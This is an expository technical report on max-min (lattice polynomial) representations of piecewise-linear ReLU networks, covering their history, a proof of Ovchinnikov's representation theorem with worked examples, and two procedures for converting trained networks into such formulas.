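# Max-min (lattice) representations of piecewise-linear neural networks

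## Networks that compute piecewise-linear functions, and the max-min form

A max-min representation of a neural network is a formula without layers that gives the same output as the network on every input. The formula takes the minimum over each of several groups of affine functions of the input, then returns the largest of those minima. Every network built from affine layers and rectified linear units (ReLU) has such a formula because it computes a continuous function with finitely many affine pieces. Mathematicians also call the formula a lattice polynomial, and engineers often call it a lattice representation.

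The max-min formula is appealing because it only compares affine functions of the raw input. In the layered network, a weight in a late layer acts on quantities that earlier layers have already mixed and cut off, so its effect on the output changes from input to input and is hard to trace. The formula can be long, however, because even a small network can have a great many pieces.

### Affine functions, ReLU units and pieces

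An affine function is a linear function plus a constant. It has the form a·x + b, or a1x1 + … + anxn + b for n inputs. Its graph is a straight line for one input and a plane for two. The ReLU function sends z to max{z, 0}, so it keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks* (2026) gives the standard definition, in which a ReLU network alternates affine maps with ReLU applied to each coordinate, and begins and ends with an affine map. Each round of ReLU counts as one hidden layer.

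The flat pieces come from activation patterns. An input's activation pattern is the list of which ReLU units are on (they receive a positive number) and which are off. For all inputs with the same pattern, each "on" unit copies what it receives and each "off" unit outputs zero. Both operations are linear, so the network is a chain of affine maps and computes a single affine function on those inputs. Once the states of the units before it are settled, each unit's state corresponds to a linear inequality on the network's input, so the inputs that share a pattern fill a polyhedron, a region with flat sides. A network with k units has at most 2^k patterns, so there are finitely many polyhedra. Because ReLU is continuous, the affine functions agree wherever the polyhedra meet.

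A ReLU network computes a piecewise-linear function, which is a continuous function that equals one of finitely many affine functions at every point. (Control engineers say "piecewise affine", which is more accurate.) Conversely, ReLU networks can compute every such function, as *Representing Piecewise-Linear Functions by Functions with Minimal Arity* (2024) notes, and a network with n inputs never needs more than ⌈log2(n + 1)⌉ hidden layers to do so.

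A linear region is a polyhedron of inputs on which the function equals a single affine function, and a piece is one of the distinct affine functions. R denotes the number of regions and N the number of pieces. N can be smaller than R because the same affine function can occur on separate regions, as Xu, van den Boom and colleagues (2016) note in the definitions of *Irredundant lattice representations of continuous piecewise affine functions*. For example, the graph of ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2) is a tent. The function is 0 for x ≤ 0, x between 0 and 1, 2 − x between 1 and 2, and 0 again for x ≥ 2, so it has four regions but three pieces.

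The tent function equals 0 for x ≤ 0, x for 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, 2 − x for 1 ≤ x ≤ 2, and 0 for x ≥ 2.

A network can also have fewer regions than possible on/off patterns of its units. *Representing Piecewise Linear Functions by Functions with Small Arity* (2023) shows a network with two inputs and three ReLU units, which computes 4 max(−x1 + 3x2 + 2, 0) − 5 max(2x1 − 3, 0) + 6 max(5x2 + 1, 0) + 8. Three units have eight possible patterns, but the three lines where they switch on or off divide the plane into only seven regions, the most that three lines can make. No input turns the first two units on while the third is off.

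### Which networks qualify

Sums, compositions and maxima of piecewise-linear functions are also piecewise-linear. A network with its trained weights held fixed therefore computes a piecewise-linear function if each of its operations is piecewise-linear.

| Operation | What it computes on a new input | Piecewise-linear? |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max{z, 0} | yes |
| Leaky ReLU | max{z, αz}, with a fixed slope α between 0 and 1 | yes |
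| Maxout unit | the largest of several affine functions | yes |
| Convolution | an affine map that applies the same weights at every position | yes |
| Max pooling | the largest value in a window | yes |
| Residual connection | a block's input plus its output | yes, if the block is |
| Batch normalisation, at inference | a shift and rescaling by stored constants | yes |
| Layer normalisation | a shift and rescaling by statistics of the current input | no |
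| GELU | z times the normal cumulative probability of z | no |
| Softmax attention | averages whose weights depend on the input through exponentials | no |

Batch normalisation is piecewise linear only at inference, when its mean and variance are constants and the operation is affine. During training, it computes the mean and variance from the current batch of examples, so the output for one example depends on the others in a way that is not piecewise linear.

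Layer normalisation never becomes a fixed affine map, because it divides by a standard deviation computed from each input. For an input with two coordinates, ignoring the small constant that prevents division by zero, the output is (1, −1) or (−1, 1), depending on which coordinate is larger. GELU is not piecewise linear because its slope changes gradually with z, whereas a piecewise-linear function has a constant slope inside each region. The same is true of sigmoid, tanh and other smooth nonlinear activations. Attention multiplies functions of the input together (queries by keys, then attention weights by values), and a product of two affine functions is generally quadratic.

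Transformers, the architecture behind current large language models, combine softmax attention with layer normalisation or a close relative of it, so a whole transformer has no exact max-min form. A feed-forward block with ReLU units does have one, as a function of the block's own input. Other cases require approximation. On a bounded set of inputs, a piecewise-linear function can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, but a guarantee about the approximation carries over to the transformer only if someone separately proves a bound on the error between them.

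### The example network

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show most of what matters:

h(x1, x2) = 1 + ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2)

One unit switches on when x1 becomes positive and the other when x2 does, so the linear regions are the four quadrants of the plane.

| Region | ReLU(x1) | ReLU(x2) | Piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 ≥ 0, x2 ≥ 0 | on | on | g1 = 1 + x1 − x2 |
| x1 ≥ 0, x2 ≤ 0 | on | off | g2 = 1 + x1 |
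| x1 ≤ 0, x2 ≥ 0 | off | on | g3 = 1 − x2 |
| x1 ≤ 0, x2 ≤ 0 | off | off | g4 = 1 |

Here R = N = 4. The graph of h bends upwards as x1 crosses zero and downwards as x2 does. A maximum of affine functions can only bend upwards and a minimum can only bend downwards, so neither will do alone. A combination works:

h = max{min{g1, g2}, min{g3, g4}}

At the point (2, 3) the network gives 1 + 2 − 3 = 0. The pieces g1 to g4 have the values 0, 3, −2 and 1, and the formula gives max{min{0, 3}, min{−2, 1}} = max{0, −2} = 0. At (−1, −2) both units are off and the network gives 1. The pieces are 2, 0, 3 and 1, and the formula gives max{min{2, 0}, min{3, 1}} = max{0, 1} = 1. The formula gets the correct value by comparing the four pieces, without testing which quadrant the input lies in.

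The vocabulary for these formulas comes from logic, with minimum corresponding to AND and maximum to OR. Xu and colleagues call each inner minimum a term and each affine function inside it a literal. The formula for h has M = 2 terms with two literals each. In larger formulas, the same affine function is often a literal in many terms. They call a maximum of minima the disjunctive form and a minimum of maxima the conjunctive form. The conjunctive (min-max) form of h is min{max{g1, g3}, max{g2, g4}}, which again gives 0 at (2, 3).

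Networks are often used as classifiers. A network with one output usually assigns one class where the output is positive and the other where it is negative. With several outputs, it usually assigns the class whose output is largest. The set of inputs assigned to a class is its decision region, and the edge of that region is the decision boundary. If the sign of h decides the class, the point (2, 3) lies on the boundary.

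A linear programme minimises a linear function subject to linear inequalities, and known algorithms solve it in polynomial time. Linear programming suits piecewise-linear networks because linear inequalities define each region and the network is affine on it. For instance, to find the smallest value of h on the part of the first quadrant where neither input exceeds 5, one minimises 1 + x1 − x2 subject to 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 5 and 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 5. The minimum is −4, at (0, 5).

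### What "lattice" means here

A lattice is an ordered set in which any two elements have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. For two numbers, these are the maximum and the minimum. If f ≤ g means that f(x) ≤ g(x) at every x, then the least upper bound of two functions is their pointwise maximum, and the greatest lower bound is their pointwise minimum. *Lattice Theory and Algebraic Models for Deep Convolutional Learning* (Angulo, 2026) uses this ordering to analyse convolutional networks.

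Affine functions alone do not form a lattice in this sense, since the maximum of x and 0 has a kink and so is not affine. Including every function that can be built from them by repeated maxima and minima gives a collection closed under both operations. By the representation theorem, this collection consists of exactly the piecewise-linear functions. A "lattice polynomial" is an expression that uses max and min where an ordinary polynomial uses addition and multiplication. Max and min obey a distributive law, min{a, max{b, c}} = max{min{a, b}, min{a, c}}, and applying it repeatedly turns any nesting of maxima and minima into a single maximum of minima.

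The word "lattice" is also used for things other than max-min formulas. Number theorists and cryptographers use it for a regular grid of points. Machine-learning practitioners use "lattice network" for a model that stores values at the corners of a grid, as in a lookup table, and interpolates between them.

### From diode circuits to neural networks

Electrical engineers wrote max-min formulas decades before ReLU networks became common. *Piecewise-Linear Network Theory* (Stern, 1956), a report based on Stern's MIT doctoral thesis, introduced symbols for "the greatest of" and "the least of" a set of functions, partly because a simple diode circuit can perform either operation on voltages. Stern's limiter, which clips x to the range from −1 to 1, is max{min{1, x}, −1}, or equally min{max{x, −1}, 1}, so a function can have more than one such formula. He modelled the plate current of a vacuum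 tube as max{0, min{f, g}}, where f and g are affine functions. He also rewrote the sum of a maximum and a minimum as a maximum of two minima, the same form as the formula for h.

Wilkinson (1963), in *A Method of Generating Functions of Several Variables Using Analog Diode Logic*, implemented the idea as a two-stage circuit. Resistor networks produced one voltage for each face of a polyhedral model of the desired function, and diode logic selected the right voltage as the output. He recognised that a distributive lattice describes this selection logic, and he tested a generator for a function of three variables. But according to Xu and colleagues, he gave no formal proof and showed how to find the groups of affine functions only for a one-variable example.

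Circuit modellers continued this work. *Minimization of lattice polynomials on piecewise linear functions (Part I)* treats functions of two variables in analog simulation, and *A representation method for PWL functions oriented to parallel processing* (1990) turns to parallel computation. Tarela and Martinez published formal proofs in 1999. In *Max-Min Representation of Piecewise Linear Functions*, Ovchinnikov (2002) proved that the form exists for every piecewise-linear function on a closed convex domain. In 2010, he pointed out that the 1999 proofs relied on an unstated assumption.

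Later work connected the formula to neural networks. *AReN* (2019) based a controller architecture on it, using small ReLU networks to compute the minima and maxima. *MorphoActivation* (2022) restated the theorem in work on new activation functions. Angulo applied it to deep ReLU networks in general, with the affine functions of their linear regions as the literals.

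## Why every such function has a max-min form

We stated the formula for h without deriving it. The proof of Ovchinnikov's theorem provides a derivation, because it gives a method for constructing such formulas.

### The theorem

Ovchinnikov takes a piecewise-linear function f on a closed convex domain, such as a box or the whole n-dimensional space. (A set is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points.) Let g1, …, gN be the distinct pieces of f. The theorem states that there are groups S1, …, SM of these pieces such that, at every x in the domain,

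f(x) = max over j of min over i in Sj of gi(x).

The converse also holds: any formula of this shape, with any affine functions as literals, defines a piecewise-linear function.

The formula uses only the affine pieces of f. For a network with several outputs, each output has its own formula. The formula is defined at every point of space, so it extends any piecewise-linear function on a box to a piecewise-linear function on the whole space.

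### Cells in which the order of the pieces is fixed

Two distinct pieces are equal either nowhere or on a hyperplane, which is a line with two inputs and a plane with three. Removing every such hyperplane from the domain, including those where f does not bend, leaves open polyhedra called cells.

No two pieces are equal anywhere inside a cell, so the difference between any two pieces cannot change sign there. The pieces therefore keep the same order, from lowest to highest, throughout the cell. The function f also equals a single piece throughout the cell, because f is continuous and can switch pieces only where two of them are equal.

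Conversely, every max-min formula is a continuous piecewise-linear function. On a cell where the order of the literals is fixed, the formula equals the same literal at every point, so it is affine there. It is continuous because maxima and minima of continuous functions are continuous.

For each cell Q, the proof of the theorem takes the minimum of all the pieces that are at least as large as f on Q. One of these pieces equals f on Q, and none is smaller than f there, so their minimum equals f on Q. The proposed formula for f is the maximum of these minima over all cells.

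The pieces of h are g1 = 1 + x1 − x2, g2 = 1 + x1, g3 = 1 − x2 and g4 = 1. Pairs of these pieces are equal on the four lines x1 = 0, x2 = 0, x1 = x2 and x1 = −x2. These lines cut the plane into eight cells, although h has only four linear regions.

| Cell | Pieces from highest to lowest | h equals | Group for the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 < x2 < x1 | g2, g1, g4, g3 | g1 | g1, g2 |
| 0 < x1 < x2 | g2, g4, g1, g3 | g1 | g1, g2, g4 |
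| x1 < 0, x2 > −x1 | g4, g2, g3, g1 | g3 | g2, g3, g4 |
| x1 < 0, 0 < x2 < −x1 | g4, g3, g2, g1 | g3 | g3, g4 |
| x1 < x2 < 0 | g3, g4, g1, g2 | g4 | g3, g4 |
| x2 < x1 < 0 | g3, g1, g4, g2 | g4 | g1, g3, g4 |
| x1 > 0, x2 < −x1 | g1, g3, g2, g4 | g2 | g1, g2, g3 |
| x1 > 0, −x1 < x2 < 0 | g1, g2, g3, g4 | g2 | g1, g2 |

The groups {g1, g2} and {g3, g4} each occur twice. Every other group contains one of these pairs and an extra piece, so its minimum is never larger than that pair's minimum, and dropping the group doesn't change the maximum. This leaves the earlier formula, max{min{g1, g2}, min{g3, g4}}.

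### Why no minimum is ever too large

The minimum for Q equals f on Q. The main step of the proof is to show that this minimum never exceeds f elsewhere. If it did at some point, the outer maximum would be too large there.

Let q be a point in Q and p a point elsewhere in the domain. It is enough to find one piece g with

g(q) ≥ f(q) and g(p) ≤ f(p).

The first inequality puts g in the group for Q, because the pieces have the same order throughout Q. The second inequality then implies that the minimum for Q is at most f(p) at p.

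To find such a piece, we restrict f to the line segment from q to p, with t running from 0 at q to 1 at p. On this segment, every piece is an affine function of t, and the graph of f consists of finitely many line segments joined end to end. From f and from every piece, we subtract the chord, which is the affine function of t that equals f(q) at t = 0 and f(p) at t = 1. After the subtraction, f is zero at both ends and each piece is still affine in t. We need a piece that is now at least zero at t = 0 and at most zero at t = 1.

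Suppose first that the difference has slope zero or less on its first linear segment. The line for the corresponding piece starts at zero and never rises, so it is at most zero at t = 1, as required.

Suppose instead that the opening stretch has positive slope. The difference then rises above zero, and it must come back down because it ends at zero. The stretch that first brings it back to zero has negative slope, so the line extending that stretch is above zero at t = 0 and at or below zero at t = 1. The piece that produces this stretch is the one needed.

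For h, take q = (−2, −1) and p = (1, 3), where h has the values 1 and −1. The chord is 1 − 2t. Along the segment from q to p, h equals g4 until t = 1/4, then g3 until t = 2/3, then g1. On the first stretch, h minus the chord is 2t. On the second it is 1 − 2t, which reaches zero at t = 1/2. The piece to use is therefore g3, which has the right values at both ends, since g3(q) = 2 > 1 and g3(p) = −2 < −1.

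So each cell's minimum is at most f everywhere and equals f on that cell. The maximum of these minima therefore equals f on every cell. It also equals f on the cutting hyperplanes, because both functions are continuous.

Ovchinnikov instead finds the piece g by induction on the number of hyperplanes that separate the two cells. *Discrete piecewise linear functions* (Ovchinnikov, 2018) shows that the existence of such a piece for every two cells is necessary as well as sufficient. It is necessary because, if f is a maximum of minima, some term equals f(q) at q, so all of its literals are at least f(q) there. At p the same term is at most f(p), so at least one of its literals is also at most f(p) there.

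### What the conditions are for

Because the domain is convex, the segment from q to p stays inside it. Without convexity the theorem can fail, as an example from Ovchinnikov shows. The domain is the part of the plane where x2 ≤ |x1|, which has a notch cut out of the top. Let f equal x2 where both coordinates are at least zero, and 0 elsewhere. This function is continuous because the two arms on either side of the notch meet only at the origin. Its pieces are 0 and x2. These have the values 0 and 1 at both (2, 1) and (−2, 1), so any formula built from them gives the same answer at the two points. But f is 1 at the first point and 0 at the second. The segment between them passes through (0, 1), which lies in the notch.

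With an extra literal, this example does have a max-min form, since max{0, min{x1, x2}} equals f on the whole domain, but the pieces of f alone are not enough. The convexity condition is a mild restriction for neural networks, because the set of allowed inputs is usually a box or the whole space. The theorem also helps with some non-convex domains. For example, Ovchinnikov extends a function on the surface of a polyhedron along rays from a point inside, then applies the theorem to the extension.

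Because the function is continuous, the difference must pass through zero as it falls. The step function that is 0 for x < 0 and 1 for x ≥ 0 is discontinuous and has no max-min formula, because its pieces are the constants 0 and 1, and maxima and minima of constants are constant. If we apply the proof to it with q = 1 and p = −1, the difference from the chord rises from zero and then jumps to a negative value at x = 0, so no piece takes it from positive to negative.

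The number of pieces has to be finite so that there are finitely many cells and finitely many stretches on each segment. The pieces also have to be affine. For example, let f be 0 for x < 0 and x² for x ≥ 0. Since x² is never below 0, the maximum of the two pieces is x² everywhere and the minimum is 0, so no max-min formula in those two pieces gives f. Ovchinnikov represents f by adding a third polynomial, x³ + x, in the formula min{max{x³ + x, 0}, x²}.

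The Pierce–Birkhoff conjecture says that every continuous piecewise-polynomial function has a max-min form if polynomials other than its own pieces are allowed. Lai and Lim (2025) proved it for regions with flat sides in *Pierce-Birkhoff conjecture is true for splines*. A preprint by Lai, Lim and Ren (2026), *Pierce-Birkhoff conjecture is false*, reports that it fails for regions with curved sides. The preprint gives a piecewise-quadratic counterexample in 30 variables and reports that the proof assistant Lean has verified it.

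### Regions without the extra cuts, and the lattice property

Cutting along every hyperplane is safe but often wasteful, since many of the cuts cross places where f does not bend. For h, we can instead start from the linear regions and give each region one minimum, taken over all the pieces that are at least as large as h on the whole region. The two quadrants with x1 ≥ 0 both give the group {g1, g2}, and the two with x1 ≤ 0 both give {g3, g4}, which yields the short formula directly.

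The shortcut can fail because two pieces may cross inside a region. A piece that is above f on one part of the region and below f on another does not qualify for the group. Leaving it out can make the group's minimum too large somewhere else.

The following function has this problem:

u(x1, x2) = −ReLU(x1 − |x2|)

The pieces of u are 0, x2 − x1 and −x2 − x1. The set where u equals 0 is not convex, so covering it takes several polyhedra, such as the half-plane x1 ≤ 0 and the two wedges 0 ≤ x1 ≤ x2 and 0 ≤ x1 ≤ −x2. Adding one region for each sloping piece makes five regions. Both sloping pieces are negative somewhere on the half-plane, since x2 − x1 is −1 at (0, −1) and −x2 − x1 is −1 at (0, 1). The group for the half-plane is therefore just {0}, and its minimum is 0. This means the finished formula can never go below 0, so it fails at (2, 0), where u is −2.

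The remedy is to cut the half-plane along x2 = 0, where the two sloping pieces are equal. On the upper half x2 − x1 now joins the group, and on the lower half −x2 − x1 does. After removing repeated and superfluous terms, the formula is

u = max{min{0, x2 − x1}, min{0, −x2 − x1}},

which gives −2 at (2, 0), as it should.

Preto and Finger (2025), in *Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks*, state a condition that rules out such failures, the lattice property. Let p_i be the piece on region Ω_i and p_j the piece on region Ω_j. The property requires that, for every two different regions, there is a piece p_k such that

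p_k ≤ p_i on all of Ω_i, and p_k ≥ p_j on all of Ω_j.

The piece p_k plays the role of g in the proof, except that it must now work for all points of both regions. The second inequality puts p_k in the group for Ω_j, and the first ensures that the minimum over that group does not exceed f on Ω_i. Cells of fixed order always have this property, because a piece that works for one point in each of two cells works for every pair of points in those cells. For general regions, a linear programme can check the first inequality by finding the smallest value of p_i − p_k on Ω_i. The inequality holds exactly when that value is not negative. The second inequality has a similar test.

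The property is sufficient for a correct formula but not necessary. The function −u, divided into the same five regions, violates it. No piece of −u is at most 0 on the whole half-plane and at least x1 − x2 on the region where −u equals x1 − x2. The region-by-region formula is still correct, because the piece that satisfies both bounds can differ from point to point in the half-plane.

In Preto and Finger's own counterexample, a function on the unit square that also has five regions, the failure does make the formula wrong. The pieces p3 and p5 are equal on a line that runs through the interiors of both Ω3 and Ω5, and no piece fits between them in the way the property requires. At a point of Ω3 where p5 is larger than p3, the minimum for Ω5 equals p5 but the true value is p3, so the maximum is too large. They fix this by splitting Ω5 along the line p5 = p3 and treating the two parts as separate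 regions. On the part where p5 ≤ p3, for instance, p3 now joins the group.

Repeated splitting of this kind always produces the lattice property eventually, at the latest when every region lies within a single cell. Failures seem to be rare in practice (one in 1,100 random networks in experiments by Preto and Finger), but without the property the formula is not guaranteed to be exact in general. Preto and Finger (2026) acknowledge this about their earlier algorithm in *A polynomial-size logical twin for neural networks*.

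### The min-max form, and a difference of convex functions

The min-max form needs no new proof. The function −f is also piecewise-linear, with the pieces −g1, …, −gN, so the theorem gives it a max-min formula. Changing the sign of everything turns each maximum into a minimum and each minimum into a maximum, which gives

f(x) = min over j of max over i in Tj of gi(x)

for some groups T1, T2, … of the pieces. The recipe changes accordingly: for each cell, take the maximum of all the pieces that are at most f there, then take the minimum of the results.

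The table for h also gives these groups. Each cell's group contains the piece that h equals there and every piece below it in the order. The cell 0 < x1 < x2 gives {g1, g3} and the cell x2 < x1 < 0 gives {g2, g4}. The groups from the other six cells either repeat one of these or add a piece to it, so they are unnecessary. The result is min{max{g1, g3}, max{g2, g4}}, the min-max form given earlier.

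The max-min form also splits f into a difference of two convex functions. A convex function is one whose graph never rises above the chord between two of its points, and a concave function is the negative of a convex one. Every term in the max-min form is a minimum of affine functions and therefore concave. Call the terms t1, …, tM. Ovchinnikov uses the fact that each term equals the sum of all the terms minus the sum of the others:

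ti = (t1 + … + tM) − (sum of all tk with k ≠ i)

The first bracket is the same for every i. Taking the maximum over i therefore means making the second bracket as small as possible:

f = (t1 + … + tM) − min over i of (sum of all tk with k ≠ i)

Sums and minima of concave functions are concave, so f is a difference of two concave functions, A − B. It is also a difference of two convex functions, because A − B = (−B) − (−A).

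For h the terms are t1 = min{g1, g2} = 1 + x1 − ReLU(x2) and t2 = min{g3, g4} = 1 − ReLU(x2). With two terms, the identity reads h = (t1 + t2) − min{t1, t2}. In convex form this is

h = [ReLU(−x1) + ReLU(x2) − 1] − [2ReLU(x2) − x1 − 2].

The original definition of h gives a simpler split, (1 + ReLU(x1)) − ReLU(x2). Such splits are never unique, because adding the same convex function to both parts leaves the difference unchanged. Ovchinnikov's identity gives a split for any piecewise-linear function, though not necessarily a short one.

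## Converting a trained network

Two procedures turn a network's weights into a max-min formula. The first lists the linear regions, finds the piece on each one and builds a term for each region. The second rewrites the network layer by layer, without listing regions, and gives every unit its own max-min formula. The region procedure is usually better when the network has few inputs and few regions, or when every literal has to be a true piece of the function. Rewriting is easier to program and is exact without any linear programmes, but its formulas become unmanageably large after a few layers unless the network is very small.

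### Listing the regions

A program can find the regions by choosing a state (on or off) for every ReLU unit and dropping the combinations that no input produces. Preto and Finger call their version NN2PWL. It handles networks whose inputs lie between 0 and 1, whose hidden units are ReLUs and whose output units clip their values to the range from 0 to 1. It works through the hidden layers in order:

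1. Start with a polyhedron of inputs and the affine functions that the previous layer outputs there. For the first layer, these are the whole input box and the input coordinates.
2. Substitute those functions into the next layer's weights. Each unit in that layer now receives an affine function z of the network's input.
3. For each combination of states in the layer, add the inequality z ≥ 0 for every "on" unit and z ≤ 0 for every "off" unit.
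4. Use a linear programme to find out whether any input satisfies all the inequalities. If none does, discard the polyhedron and with it every pattern that starts the same way.
5. On each remaining polyhedron, an "on" unit outputs z and an "off" unit outputs 0. Go on to the next layer with these functions.

Clipping the output adds three cases: below 0, between 0 and 1, and above 1. The polyhedra that remain are the regions, each with its affine function. Preto and Finger prove that these regions cover the box, that their interiors do not overlap, and that each has the correct function.

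Their small example shows how step 4 shortens the search. One hidden unit receives 4x1/3 − x2 and the other receives x1 − x2 + 1/2. The first is on and the second off only when x1 + 1/2 ≤ x2 ≤ 4x1/3. This requires x1 ≥ 3/2, which is outside the box, so the search drops this pattern before reaching the output.

NN2PWL chooses states for a whole layer before it tests the polyhedron, although it first fixes any unit that cannot change state inside the box. In a wide layer, testing after each unit takes less computation. Twenty units on two inputs have over a million (2^20) combinations of states, but their boundary lines cut the plane into at most 211 regions. Testing after each unit takes at most 2,700 linear programmes. *Towards an Expressivity-Normalized Energy-Demand Comparison of ANNs, RNNs, and SNNs* (2026) describes a depth-first search of this kind, inside a box from −10 to 10 in each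 coordinate. *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections* (2025) uses a similar tree search for networks in which some connections skip layers.

No search order helps when there are many regions. Even for a network with one hidden layer, counting them exactly is NP-hard or #P-hard, depending on how "region" is defined.

The affine function on a region also has a closed form. Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, write it as a product of the weight matrices with a mask after each hidden layer. A mask is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every "on" unit and a 0 for every "off" unit. With one hidden layer, weights W1 and W2, biases b1 and b2, and mask D, the function is

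W2 D W1 x + W2 D b1 + b2.

For h, W1 is the identity matrix, b1 is zero, W2 is the row (1, −1) and b2 is 1. If the first unit is on and the second is off, the mask removes the −1, which leaves the piece g2 = 1 + x1. The other three masks give g1, g3 and g4, and all four patterns occur.

### From regions to terms

Let Ω_j be a region with piece p_j. Another piece p_k belongs in the term for this region if p_k ≥ p_j at every point of Ω_j. The linear programme described earlier tests this by minimising p_k − p_j over Ω_j. With R regions there are about R² such tests.

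For h, each row of the following table shows the four pieces minus the piece on that region.

| Region | Piece | g1 − piece | g2 − piece | g3 − piece | g4 − piece | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 ≥ 0, x2 ≥ 0 | g1 | 0 | x2 (above) | −x1 | x2 − x1 | min{g1, g2} |
| x1 ≥ 0, x2 ≤ 0 | g2 | −x2 (above) | 0 | −x1 − x2 | −x1 | min{g1, g2} |
| x1 ≤ 0, x2 ≥ 0 | g3 | x1 | x1 + x2 | 0 | x2 (above) | min{g3, g4} |
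| x1 ≤ 0, x2 ≤ 0 | g4 | x1 − x2 | x1 | −x2 (above) | 0 | min{g3, g4} |

Four of the twelve tests succeed, each with a minimum difference of exactly 0. The other eight fail because the quadrants are infinite and the differences have no lower bound. Removing repeats from the four terms leaves the two terms in the earlier formula for h.

The next step is to check the lattice property, which requires for every two regions a piece that is low enough on one and high enough on the other. The pieces that lie on or below h throughout a region are g1 and g3 for both quadrants with x2 ≥ 0, and g2 and g4 for both quadrants with x2 ≤ 0. Each of these sets shares a piece with {g1, g2} and a piece with {g3, g4}, so the property holds for every pair of regions.

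Preto and Finger say in their 2026 paper that this check needs up to 2R³ linear programmes, since there are about R² ordered pairs of regions and up to R candidate pieces for each pair. But each inequality involves only one region and two pieces, one of them the region's own. A program that stores its results therefore needs only about 2R² linear programmes, half of which it has already run to build the terms. For 1,852 regions, that is about 7 million instead of nearly 13 billion.

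The formula can still be correct when this check fails, as it was for −u, but there is a direct test of the formula itself. For each term and each region Ω_i, find the largest t for which some x in Ω_i satisfies

p_k(x) − p_i(x) ≥ t for every literal p_k in the term.

This is again a linear programme, solved once for each pair of term and region. If t is positive, the term exceeds the function somewhere on Ω_i, and the solver returns a point where it does. If t is not positive for any pair, the formula is correct on every region.

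If the term for Ω_j is too large at some point p, the remedy is again to split the region. The proof of the theorem guarantees a piece g that is at most f at p and above p_j on part of Ω_j. Splitting Ω_j where g equals p_j gives two parts, and the tests are repeated on each. The code Preto and Finger describe counts the failures but does not repair them, and they list a correction procedure as future work.

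Enumerating activation patterns sometimes makes the split unnecessary. The function u = −ReLU(x1 − |x2|) failed earlier because the half-plane x1 ≤ 0 was a single region. Written as a network, u is −ReLU(x1 − ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2)). Both inner units switch at x2 = 0, so the enumeration cuts the plane along the same line as the repair, even though u does not bend there when x1 is negative. Activation patterns often divide the input space more finely than the function's bends do, which may partly explain why failures are rare.

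### Rewriting the network algebraically

The second procedure uses only identities for sums, maxima and minima. Let F and G be max-min forms.

| Operation | Effect on the max-min form | Number of terms |
|---|---|---|
| An affine function | a single literal | 1 |
| F + G | add every term of F to every term of G | terms of F × terms of G |
| ReLU(F) | add the term {0} | one more |
| cF with c > 0 | multiply every literal by c | unchanged |
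| −F | change the sign of every literal and swap max with min | becomes a min-max form |
| max{F, G} | put the terms of both in one list | terms of F + terms of G |
| min{F, 1} | add the literal 1 to every term | unchanged |

Adding two expressions multiplies their numbers of terms, because max{a, b} + max{c, d} is the largest of a + c, a + d, b + c and b + d. The numbers of literals inside the minima also multiply, so adding a term with three literals to a term with two gives a term with six. The second-to-last row covers max pooling, and the last row covers clipped outputs, since clipping a value to the range from 0 to 1 means taking the minimum with 1 and then applying ReLU.

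On h the procedure takes three lines:

ReLU(x1) = max{x1, 0}, with two terms of one literal each.

−ReLU(x2) = −max{x2, 0} = min{−x2, 0}, with one term of two literals.

1 + ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2) = max{min{1 + x1 − x2, 1 + x1}, min{1 − x2, 1}}.

The last line is the familiar formula, with g1 and g2 in the first term and g3 and g4 in the second.

Negative weights are more awkward in deeper networks. Suppose that a second layer applies ReLU to h and that the output gives this unit a weight of −1. The max-min form of ReLU(h) is max{min{g1, g2}, min{g3, g4}, 0}, so changing its sign gives

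−ReLU(h) = min{max{−g1, −g2}, max{−g3, −g4}, 0}.

This is a min-max form. The distributive law turns it back into a max-min form, with one term for each way of choosing one literal from every inner maximum. Here that gives 2 × 2 = 4 terms, but the number grows very quickly as the number of inner maxima increases.

Storing both forms for every unit avoids the conversion. The min-max form of h is min{max{g1, g3}, max{g2, g4}}. ReLU adds the literal 0 to each term of a min-max form, and changing the sign then gives

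−ReLU(h) = max{min{−g1, −g3, 0}, min{−g2, −g4, 0}},

with two terms instead of four. In general, use the max-min form of a unit when its outgoing weight is positive and the min-max form when the weight is negative. Both kinds then combine by the addition rule into a max-min form of the next unit's input. The min-max form of that input comes from the opposite choices.

Each step is an identity, so the final formula equals the network on every input. It does not depend on the lattice property, and the procedure never has to know where the regions are. The drawback is that it can introduce literals that are not pieces of the function. Replace x2 by x1 − 1 in h:

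1 + ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x1 − 1) = max{min{2, 1 + x1}, min{2 − x1, 1}}.

The pieces of this function are 1, 1 + x1 and 2, and it never equals 2 − x1 on an interval. The literal 2 − x1 comes from the pattern in which the first unit is off and the second is on, which would require x1 to be both below 0 and above 1. Dropping this literal leaves max{min{2, 1 + x1}, 1}, which still equals the function.

The same thing happens in any network with one hidden layer. If p hidden units have positive outgoing weights and q have negative ones, rewriting gives 2^p terms with 2^q literals each. This is one literal for each activation pattern, including patterns that no input produces. The network with three units and seven regions from the start of the report therefore gets eight literals, and −14x1 + 12x2 + 31 belongs to the pattern that cannot occur. A network with 50 hidden units would get more than 10^15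 literals, even if its function had only a few hundred regions.

Simplifying after every layer delays this growth. For instance, the converter can use a linear programme to detect an impossible pattern, then drop its literal if the formula stays correct without it. But this begins to merge the two procedures, and the rewriting loses much of its simplicity.

### The conversion theorem for ReLU networks

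*Tight Certified Robustness via Min-Max Representations of ReLU Neural Networks* (Anderson, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2023) cites Theorem 4.15 of *Learning Deep ReLU Networks Is Fixed-Parameter Tractable* (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2020) for the conversion of ReLU networks into this form. The theorem is an explicit version of Ovchinnikov's result for ReLU networks. Its proof builds the formula from ReLUs, scalings and sums, as the rewriting procedure does.

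Chen and colleagues define their networks without biases, but a network can still represent biases by carrying an extra input fixed at 1 through all its layers and using the weights on that input as the biases.

They stress that they need the particular construction and that Ovchinnikov's theorem alone would not be enough for their proof. Unlike the region procedure, rewriting produces formulas of the same shape for two networks with the same layout and the same signs of weights, so one can compare the formulas literal by literal. Chen and colleagues prove that if no literal changes by more than ε at an input, the value of the whole formula changes by at most ε there.

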